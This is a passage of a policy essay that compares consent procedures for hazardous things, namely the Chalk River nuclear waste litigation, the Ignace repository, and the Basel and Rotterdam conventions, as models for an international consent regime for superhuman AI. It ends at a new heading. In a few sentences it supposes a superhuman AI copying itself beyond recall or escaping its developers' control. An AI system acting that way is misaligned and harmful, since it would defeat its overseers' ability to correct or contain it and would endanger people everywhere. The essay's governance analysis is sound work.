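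The Commission approved construction in January 2024. It accepted that it had to consult but concluded that it had no power to decide how the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples applied in Canadian law. The federal corporation that owns the waste had already said at the hearings that it would talk to Indigenous nations but would not seek their consent because, in its view, free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) did not give them a veto.

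Kebaowek could not speak for every Algonquin nation. The Algonquins of Pikwàkanagàn consented to the project on the condition that the company keep all its commitments to limit the damage. The judge who later heard the case found no evidence that the Algonquin Nation as a whole had an agreed position. Even under a rule requiring consent, the regulator would have had to decide whether one nation could refuse for the others.

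### A court victory without a veto

Canada's constitution protects Aboriginal rights, and the courts have derived from this a duty to consult. How much the government must consult depends on how strong the claimed right is and how much harm the project could do. But if a nation has established title to the land, the government must obtain its consent or justify going ahead without it. Kebaowek did not have established title to the site, so it relied heavily on the Declaration and on a 2021 statute in which Parliament committed to applying it.

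In February 2025 Justice Blackhawk of the Federal Court largely agreed with Kebaowek. She held that the statute had made the Declaration part of Canadian law, at least as a guide to interpreting existing duties, and that the Commission should have used it to judge the consultation. She found that the mound plainly fell under Article 29, the provision on hazardous materials. The process should therefore have taken Kebaowek's laws, knowledge and practices into account, and should have aimed at an agreement.

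But she also held that FPIC is "a right to a robust process" and "not a veto or a right to a particular outcome". On this reading, Kebaowek had won a better chance to persuade the other side, but the regulator could still approve the project if thorough consultation did not lead to agreement.

The judge's reasons for rejecting a veto are open to question. Article 29 requires consent outright, which seems to be more than a right to a process. She cited a 2009 report by James Anaya, then the UN Special Rapporteur on Indigenous rights, who wrote that Indigenous peoples have no "general" veto. But in the same report he treated toxic waste on Indigenous land as a special case in which the state must actually obtain consent. She also cited Article 46, which lets states override a refusal in exceptional cases, but that doesn't show that a refusal has no legal force.

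The remedy was modest too. Kebaowek had asked the court to cancel the approval and make the company start again. Blackhawk instead ordered the company and the regulator's staff to resume consultation, aim for an agreement and finish by 30 September 2026. The Commission would then reconsider whether it had met its duty. She upheld the Commission's finding that the mound was unlikely to cause significant environmental harm. She was also worried that delay would keep the waste in substandard storage for longer.

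### The reversal on appeal

Both sides wanted more than the 2025 ruling gave them. The Narwhal reports that the company argued on appeal that its consultation had been adequate and that the Declaration was not binding, while Kebaowek argued that the court should throw out the approval altogether.

The new talks went ahead during the appeal, but Kebaowek suspended them on 24 September 2026, six days before the deadline. It said it had not received enough money to develop its own legal framework for giving consent. The regulator denied this. The funding mattered because a community with no agreed way of deciding can be consulted indefinitely without ever being able to say yes or no.

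On 16 October the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the Commission's original decision. Justice Wyman Webb held that the 2021 statute "does not immediately implement the articles" of the Declaration but provides a framework for implementing them later (Mach, 2026, *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*). If existing law conflicts with the Declaration, Parliament has to resolve the conflict in consultation with Indigenous peoples. Until then the Commission could follow the ordinary law on consultation.

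This reasoning made the argument about a veto largely irrelevant to the case, because if Article 29 adds nothing to the regulator's present duties, it doesn't matter whether the article requires consent or only a better process. Lara Koerner-Yeo, one of Kebaowek's lawyers, noted that the ruling doesn't forbid the Commission from considering the Declaration. But the Commission is also free to ignore it, so a community can hardly rely on the rights it contains.

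Webb also had to address a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court of Canada described the Declaration as incorporated into Canadian law. He found that parts of that decision did not support the idea that the Declaration automatically overrides other law. Koerner-Yeo expected the Supreme Court to want to clarify the matter, and in mid-November First Peoples Law (2026) listed a news report that Kebaowek was turning to that court. The court chooses most of the cases it hears, so it may decline this one.

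Kebaowek had more success with another argument. Kuijper Dickson (2026) reports in *Court rejects CNL’s appeal of previous species-at-risk ruling* that Kebaowek and three environmental groups had challenged a permit affecting species at risk at the site. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected the company's appeal and, according to Persaud in *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories*, sent the matter back to the minister because the reasons for the decision were inadequate. The minister may well grant the permit again with better reasons. Still, wildlife law gave Kebaowek something that the consent standard for hazardous waste did not.

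### Gitxaala and the force of the Declaration

The Supreme Court has already agreed to hear a related case from British Columbia. Gitxaala Nation challenged the province's system for registering mineral claims, which let prospectors obtain claims on Gitxaala territory before anyone had consulted the nation. British Columbia has had its own statute on the Declaration since 2019, but a trial judge ruled in 2023 that the statute did not let courts enforce the province's promise to make its laws consistent with the Declaration.

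The province's Court of Appeal disagreed in 2025, holding that the statute incorporated the Declaration into provincial law "with immediate legal effect". However, it left the province to work out with Indigenous peoples how to fix any inconsistent laws. Webb relied on this second point in the Chalk River appeal, even though many Indigenous groups regard Gitxaala as a major victory. The province appealed the Gitxaala decision, and the Supreme Court of Canada lists Kebaowek, the Algonquins of Pikwàkanagàn, and the attorneys general of Canada and several provinces among the many participants.

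A win for Gitxaala would help Kebaowek argue that the federal statute also has immediate effect, although the court could treat the two statutes differently. The win would not necessarily give either nation a veto. Blackhawk accepted that the Declaration had legal effect but found no veto in it, and the Supreme Court could do the same. Kebaowek needs to win on both immediate effect and the veto before its refusal could stop a project.

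### Why a refusal could work near Ignace

The most obvious difference is that the NWMO could have chosen another site. Suitable rock is common in Canada, and a refusal from Ignace would have made the plan slower and more expensive without ending it. At Chalk River, about 90% of the waste intended for the mound is already on the site or will come from it. Building the mound elsewhere would have required moving that waste by road or rail, which has its own risks, and probably persuading another community.

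Timing mattered as well. Ignace and Wabigoon Lake made their decisions before the NWMO had applied for permission to build. Kebaowek got money for its own review five years after the company applied, and about 80 years after the government took the land. Blackhawk acknowledged this history, but the duty to consult applies to new harm and doesn't let a community refuse what has already happened. By the time anyone asked Kebaowek about the mound, the choice was whether to move the waste from poor storage to better storage at the same place.

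The NWMO had also promised in advance to accept a refusal. Neither Canadian Nuclear Laboratories nor the regulator had made that promise, so Kebaowek had to persuade judges that the law gave it a right to refuse. I think the promise probably mattered more than the early timing, because Ontario Power Generation kept its word after years of work on the Lake Huron site. However, the company could leave its waste in storage while it looked for another solution, which made the promise easier to keep.

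A government can make this kind of promise too. In July 2026 British Columbia signed an agreement that requires Simpcw First Nation's consent for a copper mine (Bennett Jones, *BC Signs DRIPA Agreement Requiring Simpcw Consent for Yellowhead Copper Project*, 2026). A mining company can't move a copper deposit, so a refusal there would be more expensive than one at Ignace. If Simpcw refuses and the province respects the refusal, that would be good evidence that a binding commitment can work without an alternative site.

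### Which of these conditions hold for superhuman AI

The first condition fails almost completely for superhuman AI. If Ignace had refused, the fuel would have gone elsewhere and the town would have avoided the danger. Because everyone in the world bears the risk from superhuman AI, a refusal would protect the people who refused only if it stopped the project everywhere. That would hurt the developer far more than having to move the project to another site, so the developer would have much more reason to fight it.

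For superhuman AI, the closest equivalent to choosing another site may be choosing another design. A public body could refuse superhuman AI but allow narrower systems that predict protein shapes or check software for faults. The developer could then use its staff and computers to build those instead. This helps only if the narrower systems are clearly safer and the developer and its investors would accept them as a substitute.

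On timing, superhuman AI is somewhere between the two Canadian projects. It has no 75-year backlog of waste like Chalk River's, so a refusal would not leave an existing hazard in bad storage. Stopping is therefore easier to justify, although people would have to wait longer for any cures or other benefits the system might bring. However, the leading developers have already organised their companies around building more capable systems. Much of what they have bought could run other kinds of AI, so the money would not all be wasted, but their plans and their investors' expectations would be harder to redirect.

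The promise to leave is the condition that people could still create, but an AI company would find it harder to make than the NWMO did. The NWMO had no competitor waiting to bury the fuel first. If one AI company promised to stop when a named body refused, its rivals could carry on, and the public would face much the same danger from their systems. The promise would have to cover every company able to build such a system, so governments would probably have to agree on it with each other and impose it.

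Such a commitment would also have to come early. The NWMO made its commitment in 2010, fourteen years before Ignace voted, without knowing which communities might refuse or how inconvenient a refusal would be. A government that waits until a developer has a finished design and a date for the training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) will know exactly what would be lost if the answer were no, and will be under pressure to offer consultation instead.

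## The Basel Convention: consent to each shipment of hazardous waste

Governments that join the Basel Convention of 1989 promise to respect each other's refusals of hazardous waste, much as the NWMO promised to respect a refusal by Ignace. Under the convention's prior informed consent procedure, a shipment may not leave until the receiving country's government has agreed to it in writing. The treaty followed a series of scandals in the 1980s, when disposal was becoming expensive in rich countries and some firms found it cheaper to send their waste abroad.

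### Koko and the Khian Sea

Between May 1987 and April 1988, an Italian businessman brought about 3,500 tonnes of toxic waste to Koko, a small port in the Niger Delta, in five shipments, according to Down To Earth's *Strange ailments have besieged a town of Nigeria*. He told port officials that it was building material and kept it behind the house of a resident, Sunday Nana, for $50 a month in rent, or $100 according to India Environment Portal's *Against waste*. Nana was the only person who had agreed to take the waste, and he didn't know what it was. According to the Environment & Society Portal, the waste came from two Italian companies in more than 2,000 drums, which corroded and leaked into the soil and groundwater.

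Nigeria put diplomatic pressure on Italy, which had the waste removed. Olsen and Princen's *Hazardous Waste Trade, North and South* describes Koko as a catalyst for the treaty negotiations. Another was the voyage of the Khian Sea, a ship that left the United States in August 1986 with incinerator ash from Philadelphia and sailed until November 1988 in search of a country that would take it. The crew left some of the ash, described as fertiliser, on a beach in Haiti and dumped the rest at sea.

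Rich countries had their own reasons to want rules. In 1983, 41 drums of dioxin-contaminated soil from the Seveso chemical plant in Italy turned up in a barn in France.

### One shipment, step by step

Suppose a recycler in Argentina has old batteries that no local plant can process, and wants to send a container of them to a plant in Belgium on a ship that stops in Morocco. All three countries are parties to the treaty, whose current text appears in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*. Under Article 5, each has named a "competent authority" to handle notifications, usually an office in the environment ministry.

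Argentina must notify Belgium and Morocco in writing, or make the recycler do so through the Argentine authority (Article 6(1)). The notification covers such things as the composition and quantity of the waste, the disposal plant and the intended carrier. It must also state clearly how the shipment would affect human health and the environment (Article 4(2)(f)).

Belgium can agree, agree with conditions, refuse, or ask for more information (Article 6(2)). It doesn't have to give reasons, and it has no deadline. Argentina must hold the container until Belgium has consented in writing and confirmed that the recycler's contract with the plant specifies environmentally sound management of the batteries (Article 6(3)). If Belgium never answers, the batteries stay in Argentina. A country can also prohibit waste imports altogether, and other parties must then stop their exporters from sending any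 (Article 4(1)).

Morocco, as the transit state, has 60 days to respond after acknowledging the notification (Article 6(4)). Argentina normally needs Morocco's written consent too. However, if Morocco has told the other parties in advance that it does not require written consent for transit, and then does not respond within the 60 days, Argentina may let the shipment through. This is the only case in which the procedure allows tacit consent. If the ship also passed through a country outside the treaty, that country would be entitled to notice, but the treaty would not require its consent (Article 7).

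A movement document travels with the container from departure to disposal (Article 4(7)(c)). Everyone who takes charge of the waste signs the document, and the plant must report when the batteries arrive and when it has finished processing them (Article 6(9)). Belgium or Morocco can require insurance or a financial guarantee (Article 6(11)). If the recycler regularly sends the same kind of waste by the same route, a single consent can cover up to 12 months of shipments (Article 6(6) to (8)).

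If the plant can't carry out the contract and nobody finds another sound way to dispose of the batteries, Argentina must make sure that the exporter takes them back, normally within 90 days of hearing from Belgium (Article 8). The limit is normally 30 days if the shipment was illegal because of the exporter's actions, such as obtaining consent by fraud (Article 9). If the importer was at fault, Belgium must arrange the disposal. The threat of an expensive return gives exporters a reason to check the plant before shipping. But a return is possible only if workers can find the waste and load it back onto a ship, which they could not do with a superhuman AI that had copied itself.

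Even if Belgium consents, Argentina, as the exporting state, must block the shipment if it has reason to believe that the waste will not be managed soundly (Article 4(2)(e)). It can't transfer its responsibility for sound management to Belgium (Article 4(10)). Both governments therefore have to be satisfied, although an exporting government may know little about a plant on another continent.

The members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have an easier procedure for waste that they send each other for recovery. Article 11 of the convention allows such separate agreements if they protect the environment at least as well as the convention does. Under the OECD rules, authorities generally have 30 days to object after the importing country acknowledges a notification, and silence then counts as consent, even from the importing country. This is defensible between governments with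 enough staff to review notifications, but in a country with too few, the same rule would let in waste that nobody had checked.

### Why parties added a ban

Many African governments were calling for a ban on the waste trade before Nigeria discovered the drums at Koko. They had reason to doubt that consent would protect them. In 1988 Guinea-Bissau nearly accepted industrial waste from abroad for a reported $600 million, several times its annual national income. A government in that position might sign regardless of the health risks described in the notification. Officials without laboratories had to trust the exporter's description of the cargo, and a smuggler could avoid them altogether.

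In March 1994 the parties decided that OECD countries should immediately stop sending hazardous waste to non-OECD countries for final disposal, and end exports for recycling by 31 December 1997. According to the Basel Convention secretariat's history, some saw this as help for countries that kept receiving waste they couldn't manage. The decision passed despite opposition from the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and others, according to *Ban Amendment*, an account by the campaign group Basel Action Network. Opponents then argued that the decision wasn't legally binding, so in September 1995 the parties adopted it again as an amendment to the treaty.

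The Ban Amendment took another 24 years to enter into force, partly because parties disagreed about whose ratifications counted towards the required three-quarters. In 2011 they agreed to count those of states that had been parties when the amendment was adopted. Croatia's ratification, the 97th, brought the ban into force on 5 December 2019, as Digital Watch's *Basel Ban Amendment becomes law* reports. By 2025 the Convention had 191 parties and the amendment had 104, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Basel Convention* lists the EU, China and Nigeria among the amendment's parties, but not the United States, Canada, Japan or Australia.

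Under the new Article 4A, a listed country (a member of the OECD or EU, or Liechtenstein) that has accepted the amendment must prohibit exports of hazardous waste to any unlisted country, even if the importing government would agree. This removes a choice that some governments may want. India never ratified the ban, for instance, but a German company still can't send hazardous waste to a modern Indian recycling plant, even with India's consent.

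The objection that the ban is paternalistic has some force for India, but less for the ban as a whole, because well over half of the states that ratified it are on the receiving side. Those states could already refuse every shipment under the original treaty, but the ban spares them from turning down one tempting offer after another. It also makes customs officers in the exporting country, where inspection is usually better funded, responsible for stopping the waste.

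### The Probo Koala

A ban and a consent procedure both depend on someone admitting that a cargo is hazardous waste. In August 2006 the tanker Probo Koala, chartered by the commodities trader Trafigura, unloaded toxic petroleum residues in Abidjan, the largest city in Côte d'Ivoire, and a local contractor dumped them around the city. EBSCO's *Côte d'Ivoire toxic waste incident* reports about 400 tons of waste, 30,000 people seeking medical help, and 17 deaths.

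The Ban Amendment was not yet in force, but EU law already prohibited such exports, and the ship had called at Amsterdam on its way. Trafigura said the material was washings from tanks that had carried gasoline blends, and that it had permission to dispose of them. DW quotes a critic who found this implausible and accused the company of breaking three treaties. Trafigura's description mattered because the Basel Convention excludes waste from a ship's normal operations if another treaty covers it (Article 1(4)). A Dutch court later fined Trafigura for illegally exporting the waste.

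Even if an official in Abidjan did give permission, it would have meant little unless that official knew what was in the tanks. Article 9 treats consent obtained through misrepresentation as no consent. But this rule can be applied only after somebody discovers the misrepresentation, and by then people in Abidjan were already ill.

### Plastic and electronic waste

The parties have kept extending the consent procedure to new kinds of waste. A 2019 amendment added many plastic wastes from January 2021, and a 2022 amendment added all electronic waste from January 2025. The procedure still does not cover cleaner, sorted plastic, which Norway now wants to include. At a working group meeting in June 2026, Norway said exporters were passing off shredded plastic as "products" to avoid the procedure. China, the United States and several Gulf states opposed the proposal. The EU has required consent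 for its own exports of this plastic since May 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–26 June 2026* (2026).

The procedure may next be extended to used clothing. African governments want it to cover textile waste, much of which arrives as unusable secondhand clothes. But a Kenyan traders' association told the June meeting that two million Kenyans work in the secondhand trade, and a Ghanaian association also opposed the idea. Under Article 6, their governments would decide, and neither traders nor people living near the dumps would have a say.

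Some countries prefer a ban to case-by-case decisions. Malaysia told the same meeting that it had banned all imports of electronic waste, including waste that only passes through its ports.

### Delays and smuggling

PREVENT Waste Alliance and StEP's *Practical Experiences with the Basel Convention*, from a working group of about 30 recyclers, shippers and other organisations, is the best account of how the procedure works in practice. It reports that members and their contacts had waited between two months and five years for consent. A notification from Argentina to Belgium took six months in 2019, and one from Japan to Belgium took 16. Some transit states never replied. Others refused all transit, including Uruguay, whose refusal made it harder for Argentina to send waste to proper treatment plants in Europe. Ships also change route at the last minute, so a shipment that was legal when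 it left can become illegal on the way.

These respondents want faster approvals, and they were not a random sample. EERA and FEAD (2022), two European recycling and waste industry associations, also complained of backlogs of three to six months, which they attributed to some offices having only one person assessing applications. Still, long waits are plausible when the procedure sets no deadline for the importing state.

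Delay can also drive waste into the illegal trade. PREVENT Waste Alliance and StEP describe recyclers who tried to export legally, got no answer from their own authorities, and gave up, leaving the informal sector to take the waste across the border. Some exporters were advised to pay bribes at the border because it would be simpler. Customs officers sometimes held up shipments with complete papers while undeclared waste passed through the same ports.

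Nobody knows how much waste moves illegally. Only 105 of the 188 parties at the time submitted their national reports for 2019, and smugglers don't report their shipments. In 2025 the parties gave their compliance committee stronger powers. If a country persistently fails to comply, and the committee has credible information that waste sent there will be mismanaged, the committee can propose that other parties stop exporting to that country, even if the country consents to the shipments.

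The parties have been slower to reform the consent procedure itself. Russia proposed a 90-day deadline for importing states, and in 2025 the parties put off a decision. At the June 2026 meeting, African governments asked for clearer rules on what counts as a failure to respond and for guidance on tacit consent. The parties will take this up again in Panama in April 2027.

### The United States as an outsider

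The United States signed the Convention in 1990 but has never ratified it. Parties may not trade hazardous waste with non-parties (Article 4(5)) unless they have a separate agreement under Article 11. Such an agreement allows American firms to ship waste for recovery to other OECD countries, but most developing countries that accept American hazardous waste break their own treaty obligations. American law also requires consent for some hazardous exports, but not for much of the plastic and electronic scrap that the Convention now covers.

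The United States still has influence even though it isn't a party to the convention. It attends meetings as an observer, and in June 2026 it spoke against Norway's proposal and against extending the procedure to textiles. It also belongs to the OECD, where a single objection can hold up a change. EUWID (2022) reports that an unnamed member government stopped the electronic waste amendments from passing automatically into the OECD's rules.

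### Paying for consent to superhuman AI

If governments could consent to superhuman AI on behalf of their people, developers would have a reason to offer them something in return. A company could offer a poor country a large data centre, or free use of its models in schools and hospitals. The minister who signed would get the credit for the investment, and few citizens might learn what risk they had accepted. If the host country's consent were enough, the company could go from country to country, as the Khian Sea did, until some government agreed.

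A country might also agree to host a training run for a low price. Guinea-Bissau could have kept the waste out by refusing it, but refusing to host a training run would not protect a country from the risk, so it might as well take the money, as some First Nations did with mines they did not want. Unlike a government that accepts waste, the host would be taking money for a risk to every other country as well as to itself.

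However, payment doesn't always make consent worthless. Ignace negotiated a good deal of money and could still have refused. Buying consent would also become harder as more governments had to agree, and if all of them had to, the last to sign could demand an enormous sum. A more serious limit on the comparison is that the leading AI companies are mostly in the United States and China, whose governments are not poor and may want superhuman AI enough to agree without being paid.

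### Moving from consent to a ban

The Basel parties began with case-by-case consent and decided within five years that some consent should not count. States could include a similar provision in an AI treaty from the start, with a ban that applies if governments turn out to be approving training runs under pressure or on false information. Browne and the Statement on Superintelligence would put the prohibition first. Basel's history gives some support to that order, because consent was often the only protection the treaty itself offered in the decades before the ban took effect.

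But the waste ban was easier to accept than a ban on superhuman AI would be. Rich countries lost money by treating their waste at home, but they could keep making the products that generated the waste. The ban was also useful without universal support, because every exporter that joined reduced the amount of waste going to poor countries, even while Japan and the United States stayed out. A single country outside an AI ban could endanger everyone if it had enough computing power to build a superhuman system.

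The parties to the waste treaty also had time to improve it. The disasters at Koko and Abidjan were terrible for the people living there, but governments could still learn from them, meet again and change the rules. They might not be able to do that after losing control of a superhuman AI.

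## The Rotterdam Convention: consent by standing list

Under the Basel Convention, the importing government decides on each shipment of waste, or on up to a year of similar shipments. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998, which applies prior informed consent to pesticides and industrial chemicals, is simpler. Each government decides once whether to accept a given chemical, and that decision stands until the government changes it. This saves a lot of paperwork, but the procedure covers only the chemicals listed in Annex III. Any of the 167 parties can keep a chemical off that list by objecting, and a handful regularly do.

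### How a chemical gets onto the list

Suppose Norway bans an insecticide that has been poisoning farm workers. The Rotterdam Convention requires Norway to notify the treaty's secretariat within 90 days of the ban taking effect (Rotterdam Convention Secretariat, 2014, Article 5(1)). The notification must describe the chemical, its hazards and the reasons for the ban. The secretariat checks that the notification is complete and sends a summary to all parties. The process goes further only if a country in a different region, say Chad, also bans or severely restricts the insecticide and notifies the secretariat (Article 5(5)).

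The Chemical Review Committee, a group of government experts from around the world, then checks both notifications against the treaty's criteria. The committee tries to reach consensus but can recommend a listing by a two-thirds vote (Article 18(6)). It also drafts a decision guidance document that summarizes the chemical's uses and dangers for importing governments. The parties, who meet about every two years, then decide whether to list the insecticide and approve the document (Article 7).

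A developing country can propose a pesticide product for listing without banning it first if the product is causing problems under local conditions (Article 6). The treaty also counts refusing to approve a chemical for first-time use as a ban, if the refusal is meant to protect health or the environment (Article 2(b)), so governments can act before the chemical has harmed anyone.

### Nine months to reply

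After a listing, the secretariat sends the guidance document to every party. Suppose Peru has been buying the insecticide from an Indian manufacturer. Peru has nine months to consent to future imports, refuse them, or consent on certain conditions (Article 10). If it isn't ready to decide, it can send an interim response, which can be a provisional yes or no, a statement that it is still considering the matter, or a request for information or for help evaluating the chemical.

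Every six months the secretariat publishes the replies and names the parties that have not sent one. If Peru refuses, India has six months from that publication to make its exporters comply (Article 11(1)). India must also help Peru, on request, get more information and manage chemicals safely. Unlike the Basel Convention, the Rotterdam Convention doesn't require the exporting government to judge for itself whether Peru can handle the product.

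Suppose Peru never replies. If the secretariat sends the guidance document in January 2030, Peru's deadline is October, and the secretariat reports in December that Peru has not replied. From June 2031, India must stop exports of the insecticide to Peru for one year (Article 11(2)). During that year, India can still allow the exports if Peru has registered the chemical, if Peru has used or imported it before and has not prohibited it, or if the Peruvian authority gives explicit consent. After June 2032, the treaty no longer requires India to stop any of these exports.

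Silence therefore counts as a weak refusal for a limited time, and after that it is close to tacit consent. Peru would still have some protection if India had banned or severely restricted the insecticide at home, because India would then have to notify Peru before the first export each year (Article 12), though it would not need Peru's agreement.

Parties fail to reply fairly often, although Article 11(2) describes this as happening "in exceptional circumstances". The BRS Secretariat, which serves the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, gives the latest figures in *The 63rd edition of the Rotterdam Convention PIC Circular is now available*. Only 58 parties had replied for all 55 chemicals whose deadlines had passed. Of the other 109, 10 had never sent a reply. The number of parties with complete replies has risen slowly, from 54 in the previous edition half a year earlier.

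A country that missed one reply counts the same in these figures as a country that missed fifty, so they don't show how much of the trade goes ahead without a decision. They also don't show why countries failed to reply. The treaty's compliance committee has asked the secretariat to find out from the parties that never replied what is stopping them, according to the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *Exports of chemicals listed in Annex III*.

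### Refusing a chemical means giving it up

A government that refuses a listed chemical must refuse it from every country and stop its own factories from making it for domestic use (Article 10(9)). If it accepts imports only on certain conditions, it must apply the same conditions at home.

The article doesn't give a reason for this rule, but it is probably meant to stop governments from using safety as an excuse to protect local industry. Without it, a country with its own pesticide factory could refuse a foreign competitor's product as too dangerous while its farmers sprayed the local version. Under the rule, refusing the import would also end the local factory's domestic sales. The rule also makes an honest refusal more useful, since the same pesticide is just as dangerous when it is made locally.

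The rule doesn't cover production for export, which is a large gap. India reportedly made 24,000 tonnes of the insecticide chlorpyrifos in 2021 and exported half of it, according to Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency* (2025). If the parties listed chlorpyrifos and India refused to import it, India would have to stop making the half it uses at home but could still sell the other half to any country that consented.

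A government might refuse to admit American superhuman AI systems because it believes nobody can control them, while funding a national project to build one. Under a version of Article 10(9) for superhuman AI, it would also have to refuse Chinese systems and shut down its own project. Alternatively, it could admit foreign systems on condition that they pass outside safety tests, provided that its own developers had to pass the same tests.

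This would help other countries tell real fear of the technology from fear of falling behind. The government might reply that it trusts its own engineers more, or that it needs its own system to defend against everyone else's. Trusting its engineers is a poor reason if nobody knows how to control such a system. The defence argument is harder to dismiss, and a government that believed it would probably keep quiet about the dangers of foreign AI to avoid giving up its own. The rule would then suppress some sincere objections along with the dishonest ones.

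The exemption for exports would also have to end. An insecticide made for export does most of its damage where farmers spray it, but a superhuman AI built for foreign customers could escape control in the country where it was built or anywhere else.

### Chrysotile and paraquat

The parties can add a chemical to Annex III only by consensus (Article 22(5)(b)). They can amend the treaty itself by a three-quarters majority if all efforts at consensus fail, although an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. A listing binds every party, which is one reason to require every party's agreement, but the consensus rule also gives a country that sells a dangerous chemical a veto over whether its customers must be asked.

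Chrysotile, or white asbestos, shows how long an objection can last. It causes cancer, as all forms of asbestos do, and the other five forms are already on the list. In 2006 the parties agreed that chrysotile met the criteria, but they have failed to list it since. Canada, once a large exporter, was among the objectors until 2012, by which time its mines had stopped production. Russia and Kazakhstan, which still export it, have objected since then. Six countries opposed the listing in 2023 and six in 2025.

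Paraquat is a weedkiller, and swallowing a mouthful can be fatal. In 2013 the parties agreed that strong liquid formulations of it met the criteria for listing. The draft report of the 2025 meeting, published by the Rotterdam Convention (2025), shows that they considered these formulations at six meetings up to 2023 without listing them, and the 2025 meeting was the seventh. In the meantime, the Chemical Review Committee also recommended listing paraquat in general. Eight African countries, including Senegal, Mali and Burkina Faso, then submitted further notifications against it, but the committee took no further action because it had already recommended listing. More bans could not help, since the listing was now held up at the conference of the parties.

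### The 2023 vote on a second list

To get around the vetoes, Switzerland, Australia and Mali proposed a second list, Annex VIII, for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the parties could not agree to put in Annex III. A dozen other countries later joined as sponsors, though Mali dropped out. According to the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *Proposal to amend the Rotterdam Convention* (2023), the annex would have applied only to parties that ratified it, once three-quarters of all parties had done so. Those parties could then have listed a chemical by a three-quarters vote, and exporters would have needed the importing country's explicit consent.

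Delegates at the May 2023 meeting argued bitterly, even about who should chair the discussions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 May 2023* (2023) describes the last day. China argued that the proposal really amended Annex III and so needed consensus. Russia and Saudi Arabia said it had changed so much during the meeting that its sponsors should have to resubmit it six months before the next one. Thirty countries, including Japan, Kenya and Brazil, wanted to postpone the matter. Nigeria called for a vote, and Russia appealed twice against holding one but lost both appeals in secret ballots.

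In the final ballot, 92 of the 132 parties voting supported the new annex. That was 70%, seven votes short of the 99 needed. India pointed out that the 40 countries that blocked it represented more than half the world's population. That figure counts against the view that majority voting would simply have let the world overrule a few exporters.

Even if the amendment had passed, the countries blocking the listing of chrysotile and paraquat would not have had to ratify it. If they didn't, their exporters could have ignored the second list.

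### Two chemicals listed in 2025, and eight left over

The parties considered ten chemicals for listing when they met in Geneva in April and May 2025. They listed two pesticides, carbosulfan and a concentrated form of fenthion, both of which some countries had blocked for years. Down To Earth reports that the agreement on fenthion surprised many delegates. Some wondered whether anybody still made it, and others thought advice on alternatives might have persuaded the countries using it.

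The parties put off the other eight until their next meeting, in Panama in April 2027. The source for the objections in this table is Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025), except for India's objection to chlorpyrifos, which Down To Earth reports.

| Chemical | Main use | Objectors in 2025 | Have the parties agreed that it meets the criteria? |
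|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile asbestos | Building materials | Six countries | Yes, in 2006 |
| Strong liquid paraquat formulations | Weedkiller | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Guyana, Paraguay, Venezuela | Yes, in 2013 |
| Acetochlor | Weedkiller | Several countries | Yes, in 2019 |
| Paraquat in general | Weedkiller | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay, Venezuela | No |
| Iprodione | Fungicide | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Iran | No |
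| Chlorpyrifos | Insecticide | Russia, India | No |
| Mercury | Industrial processes | Argentina, Kyrgyzstan, Russia | No |
| Methyl bromide | Fumigation | Iran, Russia; India had reservations | No |

The failure to list chlorpyrifos was the strangest. It can harm children's brain development, and on 4 May the parties to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, agreed to eliminate it worldwide. Four days later, the parties to the Rotterdam Convention, many of them the same governments meeting in the same city, could not agree to require exporters to get consent before selling it. The consent procedure would still have been useful, because the Stockholm decision temporarily exempts a long list of uses, and trade for those uses will continue.

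One possible explanation is that the two decisions bind governments differently. Allan, Dubrova and colleagues (2025), in *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*, mention that India is an "opt-in" party to the Stockholm Convention, so a new ban there doesn't apply to India until India accepts it. A listing in Annex III would have applied to India automatically. If that was the reason, India found the ban easier to agree to than the consent rule because it could postpone the ban.

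### Why countries block, and what others reply

Objectors mostly say that a listing damages trade even though it bans nothing. They have a point about the indirect effects, since the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats any pesticide in Annex III as highly hazardous, and a separate global agreement aims to end the agricultural use of such pesticides by 2035. Argentina also complains that private certification bodies, whose labels farmers need to sell to some foreign buyers, treat a listing as a ban. Others said that listing acetochlor would raise farmers' costs.

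Supporters of listing reply that a study on the convention's website found no conclusive evidence that listing affects prices or trade. That is weaker than evidence that listing has no effect. *Unblocking the Rotterdam Convention* (2023), by PAN UK, which campaigns against hazardous pesticides, argues that private certifiers act against these chemicals before they are listed. Observers at the 2025 meeting said much the same. The trade argument was particularly weak for chlorpyrifos because, as several delegations told the two objecting, the Stockholm decision had already marked it as highly hazardous.

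Many governments also worry about food. They told the 2025 meeting that they had no affordable substitute for paraquat on resistant weeds, or for chlorpyrifos against locusts, and that small farmers would suffer most. Those may be good reasons to keep using a chemical, but they are less convincing as reasons to stop other countries from deciding about it, because a government that needs paraquat could consent to importing it the day after the listing. For this reason, several countries that still use the disputed chemicals supported listing them.

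Objectors also question the science. One said that the risk evaluation for paraquat relied on a product no longer typical of those on sale, and on farmers who had worn the wrong protective equipment. Brazil thinks the committee relies on national bans that "clearly lack in quality". Supporters answer that the committee's task is to check notifications against the treaty's criteria, and that it need not carry out its own full risk assessment. But disagreement about the science can't be the whole explanation, because the parties had already agreed that chrysotile, acetochlor and the strong paraquat formulations met the criteria.

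Earth Negotiations Bulletin concludes that producer countries are holding up almost all of the remaining chemicals, while countries that used the chemicals had blocked the two listed in 2025. This fits chrysotile and India's position on chlorpyrifos well. It fits paraquat less well, because the objectors are big farming countries that talked mainly about their growers. All the objecting countries have money at stake in the chemical's continued use.

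Governments can't agree on a remedy either. Brazil proposed a permanent committee to examine the treaty's effectiveness, including how the experts do their work. The EU and others opposed this, and some said the trouble starts only when a few parties block the experts' recommendations. Kazakhstan suggested dropping any item still unfinished after three meetings, but withdrew the idea, which would have rewarded the countries that had blocked chrysotile for longest. The parties eventually settled on more training for committee members, better translation and a request for more information.

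### Who would control the list for superhuman AI

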